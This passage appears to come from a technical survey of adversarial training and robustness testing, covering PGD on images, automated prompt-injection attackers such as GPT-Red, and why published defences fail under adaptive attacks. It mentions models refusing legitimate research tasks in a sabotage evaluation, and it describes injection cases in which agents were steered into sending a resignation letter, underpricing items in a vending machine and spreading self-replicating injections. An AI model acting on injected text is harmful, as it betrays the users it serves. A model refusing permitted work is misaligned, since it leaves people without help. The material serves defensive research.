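The linear classifier with weights 2, −3 and 1 gave its worst input, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4, a score of −0.1 and the wrong answer, "unsafe". One round of training can correct this. For a linear model, the outer loop can raise the score by adding a small multiple of each input to the corresponding weight. With a multiple of 0.05, the weights become 2.045, −2.945 and 1.07. The worst change within the same limit now leaves a score of about 0.1, so the classifier answers "safe".

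Nobody can calculate the worst input to a deep network so directly. Mądry and colleagues approach it in small steps:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Calculate, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Move any pixel that has gone too far back to the limit.
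5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then take the next batch.

The first five steps are a search called projected gradient descent, or PGD. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and used seven PGD steps of size 2. Each PGD step needs about as much computing as an ordinary training update, so with seven steps plus the update itself, training needs roughly eight times as much computing.

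| Network and test | CIFAR-10 images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, 7-step attack | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training, 20-step attack | 45.8% |

When Mądry and colleagues weakened the inner loop by using a single large step instead of several small ones, the network learned to handle the resulting images but had no resistance to PGD. The network also had to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task well from unaltered images.

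Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient-based attacks within the same limits. To see whether PGD was missing much worse inputs, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses, so they reasoned that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their tests with other attacks supported the conjecture.

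Progress since then has been slow. The top entry for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is a network from 2024 with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, but it still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test photographs when an attacker makes small changes to the pixels.

### Words, embeddings and activations

PGD works by making small changes to its input, which isn't possible with words, so researchers have adapted the inner loop to language models in three ways.

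The most direct way to find attacks to train on is to search for actual text, but this can be very slow. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some earlier methods took hours to produce one attack, which is too long for a training loop that needs thousands. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced a faster method, which keeps a pool of attack strings and improves them a little as training goes on. The model trained this way resisted such strings much better than Meta's Llama 2 chat models did, but prompts that another model had written in ordinary language still often succeeded against it.

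Another approach is to attack the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts each token before processing it. These numbers can be changed slightly, so PGD works on them almost as it does on pixels. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion weights against altered embeddings. The models became much more resistant to jailbreaks in real text and largely kept their usefulness. The resistance might not have carried over to real text, because most altered embeddings don't correspond to any word a user could type.

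Latent adversarial training alters a model's activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute from the input. The idea is that many different prompts can lead to a similar harmful internal state, so if training can produce that state directly, the developer doesn't need to find any of the prompts. In a 2024 experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, the inner loop changed the activations to make a harmful answer more likely, and the outer loop trained the model to give a safe answer anyway. The resulting models resisted jailbreaks better than models trained with the HarmBench team's method, and training them took a small fraction of the computing.

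Latent adversarial training also produced the improved backdoor removal that *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports. Adversarial training on prompts failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Latent adversarial training alters the model's activations instead, which can sometimes produce the hidden behaviour without the trigger, so that training can correct it.

The largest published efforts since then have returned to text attacks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI wanted to protect agents from prompt injection, where an attack succeeds when the agent takes a specific action, such as sending a password to a particular address. Language models had also become good enough to write such attacks.

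### Google DeepMind's training of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against injections. In the main tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event that contains an injection. The injection tells Gemini to send the attacker private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, so the same injection has to work across hundreds of conversations.

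Three automated attackers searched for injections. In the actor-critic attack, one model proposed an injection and another suggested improvements. A tree search tried several versions, developed the promising ones and dropped the rest. The third attacker added random tokens and kept those that made the attack more likely to succeed. None of the three updated its own weights. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, an attacker could produce a highly successful injection for less than $10.

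Google DeepMind then built its training data in three steps:

1. It generated many realistic conversations with different tools, topics and private details.
2. It inserted injections that had succeeded against the model. A fourth method produced thousands of variations on the attackers' best results.
3. It produced a good answer to each attacked conversation by running the model with an extra warning about private data. A filter kept only answers that ignored the injection and completed the user's task.

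Google DeepMind used these answers for supervised fine-tuning and added reinforcement learning against attacks. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues then ran new attack searches against the trained model. The table shows how often each attacker's best injection succeeded.

| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
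|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points. Resistance to random tokens carried over fully to the calendar tool, but resistance to the tree search barely did. Training also didn't increase the number of queries that search needed. It found its best calendar injection for Gemini 2.5 in only 2,160 queries, half as many as for Gemini 2.0.

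Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested with old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though none of the tools in those prompts had appeared in the adversarial training. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested only these attacks.

The two models differ in more than adversarial training, so the table doesn't isolate its effect. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it more vulnerable, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better. If so, the training helped more than the table shows.

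Adding the warning about private data to Gemini 2.5 cut the tree search's success rate on the calendar task to 6.2%. The same warning had cut it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training. In this test, the warning reduced the attack's success far more than the training did, though it could also stop a user from sharing private data on purpose.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

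An attacker that only searches starts afresh on each task, but one trained with reinforcement learning can use what worked on earlier tasks. OpenAI had tried this by 2024, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). It is a common problem that attackers rewarded only for success tend to repeat one trick, while those rewarded for variety produce attacks that fail. To address this, the researchers generated many different attack goals in one step and handled the attacks separately.

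OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a trained attacker that the company used in December 2025 against the agent in Atlas, its web browser. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker revises and retests the draft, several times if necessary, before submitting a final version. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage.

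Reinforcement learning suits this task because the reward often comes late. An attack may have to steer an agent through dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it worked. In one example, the attacker planted an email containing a prompt injection in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI trained a new checkpoint of the browser agent on attacks that still worked and released it to all Atlas users. It did not publish the attacks' success rates before and after this training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI also said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

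### GPT-Red and self-play

The Atlas attacker practised on an agent that OpenAI retrained later. In self-play, attacker and defender train at the same time, so each faces an opponent that keeps improving. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way, and its July 2026 paper describes the procedure:

1. The training program chooses a task, such as editing code or answering email, and one defender from a group of models.
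2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of one email, and a goal, such as leaking a password.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the threat model, for example by changing the user's own instructions. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task.
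6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without the checks in step 4, GPT-Red could earn rewards for attacks that no outsider could carry out, and the defender would learn to resist those instead of realistic ones. The defender's reward for completing the task keeps it from winning by refusing everything.

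The group of defenders keeps the attacks varied. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI then trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with fixed weights. Many attacks that worked on one defender failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

OpenAI also compared self-play with simpler methods on a smaller model. It trained defenders against an attacker with fixed weights, one with fixed weights that could try out its drafts, and one that trained alongside the defender, as in self-play. The self-play defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust. In self-play, the attacker's success rate rose as it found a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. This is the best published evidence that training the attacker helps,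 because the defenders all started from the same point. However, the experiment covered only direct attacks through the chat, not injections hidden in emails or files.

The full version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights. Training it took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent commercial models. On ten tasks of stealing data from a coding agent, it did about as well as an ordinary GPT-5.5 on the easy ones and kept making progress on the hard ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. After practising in a simulation, it also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to sell expensive items for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

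After GPT-Red's training had finished, OpenAI used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 therefore trained against a strong attacker that no longer learned from it.

| Test | GPT-5.6's result |
|---|---|
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Human attacks from a 2025 contest | resisted all of them |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
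| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task kept out of training | resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |

In the first kind of attack, the injected text looks like notes the model has already made, so the model may treat the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. For the last row, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also kept all coding agents out of this training. These results are much worse than the 0.05% success rate OpenAI reports for GPT-Red's direct attacks, and are probably a better guide to how GPT-5.6 would handle a strong attack it hasn't seen.

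OpenAI also told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026) that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-5 and less than 23% against GPT-5.6. These comparisons have the same weakness as Google DeepMind's, because GPT-5.6 differs from the older models in many ways and OpenAI has not published results for a version trained without GPT-Red.

### One model on both sides

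Liu and colleagues tried a form of self-play against jailbreaks that uses fewer resources, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without access to the attacker's reasoning. Half of the game involves harmless requests. The attacker can disguise a harmful request as an innocent one, or make an innocent request look harmful and win if the defender refuses it.

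The defender's main reward has two parts, one for avoiding harmful content and one for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1 point, the totals are:

| Request | Defender's response | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | helps safely | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

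The attacker's score on these two parts is the negative of the defender's. If half of the requests are harmful, a model that refuses everything averages 1 point, while a model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones averages 2. Training therefore favours the second model, if the automatic judge can also tell the requests apart.

Liu and colleagues also analyze a simpler version of the game, in which a plain refusal scores zero and a harmful answer scores below zero. They prove that every answer is safe at equilibrium, where neither attacker nor defender can do better by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still led to a harmful answer, the attacker could gain by using it, and the defender could gain by refusing it. The proof doesn't show that training will ever reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means whatever the judge scores as safe. Across tests on five models with 3 to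 14 billion weights, training cut attack success by up to 95% in models that had already had safety training.

Training against the changing defender also made the attacks 17.8% more varied than training against a fixed one. The attacker trained against a fixed defender drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns.

### What adversarial training costs

The extra computation is easiest to measure for images, where a seven-step search for an attack makes each training update take about eight times as much computation. For agents, each attempt can be a whole task with many actions, and OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, tries several drafts before submitting one. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much reinforcement learning as it uses for a commercial model. Few other developers could afford this, though OpenAI can reuse GPT-Red on later models.

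Adversarial training also makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks trained against attacks up to the usual limit of 8 got between 82% and 94% right, while the ordinary reference network got 99.44%. The loss was still substantial between networks of the same design, so older or smaller designs don't explain all of it.

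Language models seem to lose less general ability from this training. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable decline in Gemini 2.5's other abilities, and the model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's general abilities were unaffected. Neither company compared its model with an otherwise identical one that skipped this training, so other improvements could have hidden a small loss. Liu and colleagues, however, found that training only on the game's reward could make the model worse at conversation, and they countered this by mixing in ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers.

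The difference may arise because a prompt injection usually leaves the user's request intact, so a model can learn to ignore it without getting worse at the task. An image classifier, by contrast, has to give the same answer for every image within the limit, and some of the patterns that help it on ordinary photographs are easy for an attacker to change.

Needless refusals are a more likely side effect for language models. A model that trains mostly on attacks may learn to treat anything unusual as an attack. The difficulty for an agent is that it sometimes should follow instructions in outside text. If a user asks it to install a program using the guide in a folder, it has to follow the guide but ignore a line that tells it to upload the user's passwords. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for needless refusals and found no increase. Developers can also add harmless requests that resemble attacks to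 the training data, as Liu and colleagues did.

A model trained to attack other models is also a security risk. GPT-Red found working attacks on almost every model OpenAI tried it on, and anyone who stole its weights could use it against other companies' products. OpenAI keeps it separate from its public models and doesn't plan to release it. A developer that trains such an attacker therefore has one more set of weights to protect inside its training cluster.

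### Does it only chase known attacks?

The main objection to adversarial training is that a model learns to resist the attacks its developer has found, and attackers then find others. For example, in September 2026, after GPT-5.6 had finished training, GPT-Red found injections that spread between agents in a simulation because each agent copied the injection into its own emails and files. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI plans to train future models against this behaviour.

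GPT-Red also has known gaps, because it has trained less on images and on attacks that unfold over a long conversation, a method human attackers are good at. Tests by the network company Cisco suggest how much the second gap could matter. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded nearly 25% of the time over several turns, about nine times as often as single prompts. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.4 against earlier versions of GPT-Red. For Claude models, the success rate rose from a few percent to between 11% and 16%, while Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better over several turns. Cisco tested finished models for harmful answers, so its results don't show whether adversarial training caused this weakness or failed to fix it.

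The best evidence for the objection comes from a benchmark that OpenAI didn't design. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on Gray Swan's injection benchmark:

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% |

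A 20% chance within 15 attempts works out to about 1.5% per attempt if the attempts are independent, which is consistent with OpenAI's result of less than 4%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained with the full GPT-Red, did hardly any better than its predecessor, although OpenAI's tests had shown large gains over older models. Much of the improvement may therefore be specific to attacks like GPT-Red's.

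OpenAI's and Gray Swan's tests rank the GPT-5.6 models differently. In OpenAI's tests, hidden injections had an average success rate of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, TechRepublic reports. Sol was therefore the least robust of the three in those tests, though it was the most robust on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Still, adversarial training does more than teach a model to recognise particular prompts. Gemini 2.5 resisted random-token attacks through a calendar tool it had never trained on. GPT-5.6 resisted at least half of GPT-Red's strongest attacks after training only on weaker ones. It also resisted every human attack from the 2025 contest, though those were fixed attacks developed against other models.

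Finding attacks early is also valuable in itself. OpenAI's Atlas attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human red teaming or outside reports. Outside researchers discovered the attack that imitates a model's reasoning at around the same time as GPT-Red did, so outsiders would have had it anyway. OpenAI was able to train against it before releasing GPT-5.6.

The disagreement is about whether training against one attacker can protect a model from all the others. For small changes to images, training against PGD comes close, because its many searches end at about the same loss and other gradient-based attacks do little better. There is no comparable attacker for text. GPT-Red may be the strongest attacker anyone has trained, but the Gray Swan results suggest that a model that resists it can still be vulnerable to people who attack in other ways. Training against a more varied group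 of attackers should help, and developers can test the result with attackers that weren't used in training.

Some models can hold attackers to a low success rate. In Gray Swan's latest tests, an attacker's chance of success across 15 attacks was 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. It is unclear from these figures how much of Gemini's advantage comes from adversarial training.

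Developers can also add protection around the model to stop attacks that it fails to resist. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 alone succeeded 3.7% of the time. With a scanner for incoming text and a separate check on dangerous actions, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. Attacks on the older Sonnet 5 without these protections succeeded only 0.93% of the time, so a newer model isn't always more robust.

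## When a robustness result can be trusted

A low attack success rate can mean that a model is robust or that its testers attacked it badly. Failed attacks can't prove robustness, however many there are, because a better attacker might still succeed, and one success is enough to disprove the claim. Researchers have learned much of what they know about bad tests by repeating published ones with stronger attacks, which have usually succeeded.

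### Hidden gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient to decide how to change each pixel. Some defences make the gradient useless without making the classifier any harder to fool. Suppose the developer of the linear classifier with weights 2, −3 and 1 adds a step that rounds each input to the nearest tenth. Raising an input from 1 to 1.01 now has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails. The inputs 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 still produce a score of −0.1 and the wrong answer, but a tester who tried only the gradient attack might conclude that the classifier is robust.

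Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven hid their gradients through randomness, steps like rounding, or calculations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers estimated the gradients in other ways and attacked again, within each defence's stated limits on the attacker. Six of the seven then classified at most 9% of images correctly, and the seventh classified 55% correctly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not hide its gradients and kept 47% accuracy, in line with its original claims.

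Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason.

| Result of the test | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step works better than many small ones | a longer search should do at least as well |
| Attackers without the weights beat attackers who have them | extra knowledge should never hurt |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails | the gradient attack is missing nearby errors |
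| A much larger limit barely raises the success rate | more freedom should help the attacker |
| Some attacks fail even with no limit at all | an attacker who can replace the whole image should always win |

The same reasoning applies to language models. When Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the final version of Tulu 3, ready-made templates worked far more often than a search using the model's weights. The search was probably a weak attack, so this result doesn't show that Tulu 3 resists attackers who have its weights.

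### Attacks that did not adapt

Adaptive attacks are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. The share of defences tested with them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). But when Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 recent defences, every one was substantially less accurate under attack than claimed. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

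One of the 13 defences made a network's output jump abruptly when the image changed slightly, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the surrounding area. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using gradients averaged over many nearby points, and the accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better, so adding the defence had made the network less robust.

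Another defence looked for altered images by adding noise and checking how much the classifier's scores changed. It had reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks tend to leave the classifier either unusually confident or close to changing its answer, and the detector relied on these patterns. When the researchers searched for altered images with ordinary-looking scores, they fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none.

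No single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is a problem for a developer who wants to test twenty checkpoints automatically. The conclusion is less certain than it was in 2020, because language models can now revise an attack without human help, but automated attacks still miss weaknesses that people find.

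### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers working on language models repeated many of the old mistakes. They often tested new defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks or with general-purpose attacks that used little compute. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 such defences with adaptive attacks, including automated searches, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and a public contest with more than 500 participants. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero.

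| How the defence works | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
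| Runs a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The success rates of adaptive attacks aren't comparable across defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original test tasks.

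MetaSecAlign also illustrates the problem with testing a model on attacks that resemble its training attacks. Its developers trained it on injections built from a mixture of rules and searches, and the resistance it learned barely extended to new ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training on images, which failed when researchers trained on a fixed set of altered pictures. Even tests on attacks kept out of training can give misleading results if those attacks come from the same source as the training attacks. For example, GPT-5.6 improved greatly in OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red but hardly improved on Gray Swan's benchmark.

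People were still the best attackers. Together, the contestants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. A developer who relies only on automated attacks will therefore miss weaknesses that a determined crowd would find. Because the result compares hundreds of people with one program, it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program.

The main objection to these results is that the test conditions favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power and gave the search access to each detector's confidence score, which a commercial product can keep secret. They say they wanted to know whether a defence could hold, not how much effort it took to break. A developer needs to know both, since a defence that lengthens an attack from minutes to days will stop many attackers. Even so, none of the original claims came with a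 warning that the defence worked only against attackers with little time.

### Re-tests in 2026

Later work supports the same conclusion for defences that depend on the model. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a re-test of Circuit Breakers in which Schwinn and Geisler made only three changes to the original evaluation's attack and reached a 100% success rate on both released models. It also cites attacks that produce a harmful answer while keeping the model's internal activity indistinguishable from normal. This is a problem for backdoor detectors that rely on internal activity, because their excellent scores usually come from tests in which nobody tried to evade them.

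*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker model that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to try to make a chatbot reveal secrets in its instructions. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the chatbot's model to protect itself eventually failed. The only set-up that didn't fail used an ordinary program to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This check is easier than general safety filtering because the developer knows in advance exactly which secrets to look for.

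Progent, another defence outside the model, restricts which actions an agent may take. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on it succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. The paper calls its results preliminary and has a sample size of only three for this comparison, so the fall means little. But the results show no jump to over 90% like the one Nasr and colleagues saw elsewhere.

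Some researchers now include adaptive attacks in their tests from the start. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attacker up to 10 rounds against each defended agent and separately tests attacks reused from a different agent. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), every figure comes from an attacker who knows the defence, except for one defence, identified in the paper, where this would have taken too many resources.

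Even a simple form of adaptation can change the results. When attackers in Cisco's tests could continue a conversation after a refusal, their success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%, Help Net Security reports. Their success rate against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast reached 88%, but turning on the model's reasoning mode roughly halved that rate.

### When the judge is wrong

An unreliable judge can ruin an otherwise good test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. The judges are probably more accurate than this in ordinary use, because the human labels covered only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. That left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right.

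The result still matters for attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and an attacker collects 100 answers to one request. If the errors are independent, the judge has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success even when all 100 answers are harmless. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

A judge's errors can also make the measured attack success rate too low. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 answers and found that the judge had missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones, so the measured rate on that sample was about 6 percentage points too low.

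A developer can correct for both kinds of error by having people label a sample:

corrected success rate = measured success rate × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of the judge's reported successes that people confirm, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge finds. If the judge reports 80% success with a precision of 60% and a recall of 90%, the corrected rate is 53%. The sample used to measure precision and recall has to come from the same model and attack, because a judge that does well on ordinary harmful answers may do badly on the strange text that some attacks produce.

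Judges can also be attacked. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that surrounding a harmful answer with harmless-looking text changed the verdicts of general language models between 57% and 100% of the time. A classifier trained as a judge changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time, but a search using the classifier's weights fooled it on 21 of 30 harmful answers. A model in training could learn the same trick by accident if the developer uses the judge's verdict as the reward.

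Human checks have limits too. The two experts who labelled the 270 answers disagreed fairly often, and some requests have no clear answer. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, which is practical for a few hundred successes but not for testing every checkpoint.

### Safety by refusing

Developers can easily lower the attack success rate against a detector by setting it to flag text that looks less suspicious, but it will then block more harmless text too. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, many of the injections that beat the detectors looked like routine office notes. A stricter setting would have caught more of these injections but also blocked more real notes, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences did.

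Rules outside the model can also block too much legitimate work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* cites a benchmark of open-ended tasks on which Progent and two similar systems did this. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage AI research and found no confirmed cases, but two of the models often refused legitimate research tasks. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so the refusals make the result less informative.

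Developers should test harmless tasks and attacks with exactly the same settings. If they use a strict filter for the attacks and a loose one for the harmless tasks, the results don't show that any single version of the system is both robust and useful.

### Standard suites and outside testers

A standard set of attacks can prevent the simplest mistakes in testing image classifiers. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which combines three attacks that use gradients with one that only observes the classifier's outputs. Its settings are fixed, so a developer can't choose weak ones by accident or on purpose. They tested more than 50 published models with it and found lower robust accuracy than reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

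RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its leaderboard. This makes the networks' scores comparable, but a better attack could still lower them. The leaderboard generally excludes networks with random outputs or useless gradients, because AutoAttack may overestimate their robustness.

Nothing as reliable exists for text. Public collections such as HarmBench and AgentDojo supply useful tasks, but a good score on them is weak evidence of robustness. Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign, for example, did well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks but badly against adaptive attacks.

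Outside testers have less reason to test a model leniently. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, made 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models by combining more than 60 publicly known techniques, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons.

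| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Small faults in the test could not explain differences this large. But FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", because it covers only known techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute, which develops its own attacks, reported in December 2025 that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, but the testers still found a way past every system they tried.

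### What zero successes can prove

Two of FAR.AI's four models had no failures at all, and so did the program that checked answers for secrets. To see how much such a result proves, suppose each attempt has a true success rate p and testers make n independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

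(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 0.99%, so the true rate could be about 1%. An attacker who made 300 attempts against a model with that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
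| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |

In Anthropic's best browser result for Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios.

The calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the 300 attempts were 10 tries at each of 30 tasks, and the attack either always succeeds or always fails on a given task. The nine extra tries at each task then add no information, and the limit becomes 9.5% of tasks instead of 1% of attempts.

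A robustness result covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. FAR.AI chose 1,000 of its attacks on each model at random from its techniques, so the success rate of such random combinations can reasonably be put below 0.3% for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure doesn't apply to techniques FAR.AI hadn't included. The 15,000 attacks on the secret-checking program weren't independent, because the attacker learned from each failure. The 0.02% figure is therefore at best a rough guide, and an attacker who finds a method that works may succeed with it every time.

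### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no attack within stated limits can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of. For large image classifiers, the best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed into its standard form in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original image can't overturn it.

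The size of change that the proof covers is

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise.
- p is the proven minimum share of noisy copies that get the winning answer.
- Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

For example, Φ⁻¹(84%) is about 1, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5. The radius is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers at this radius for 49% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection.

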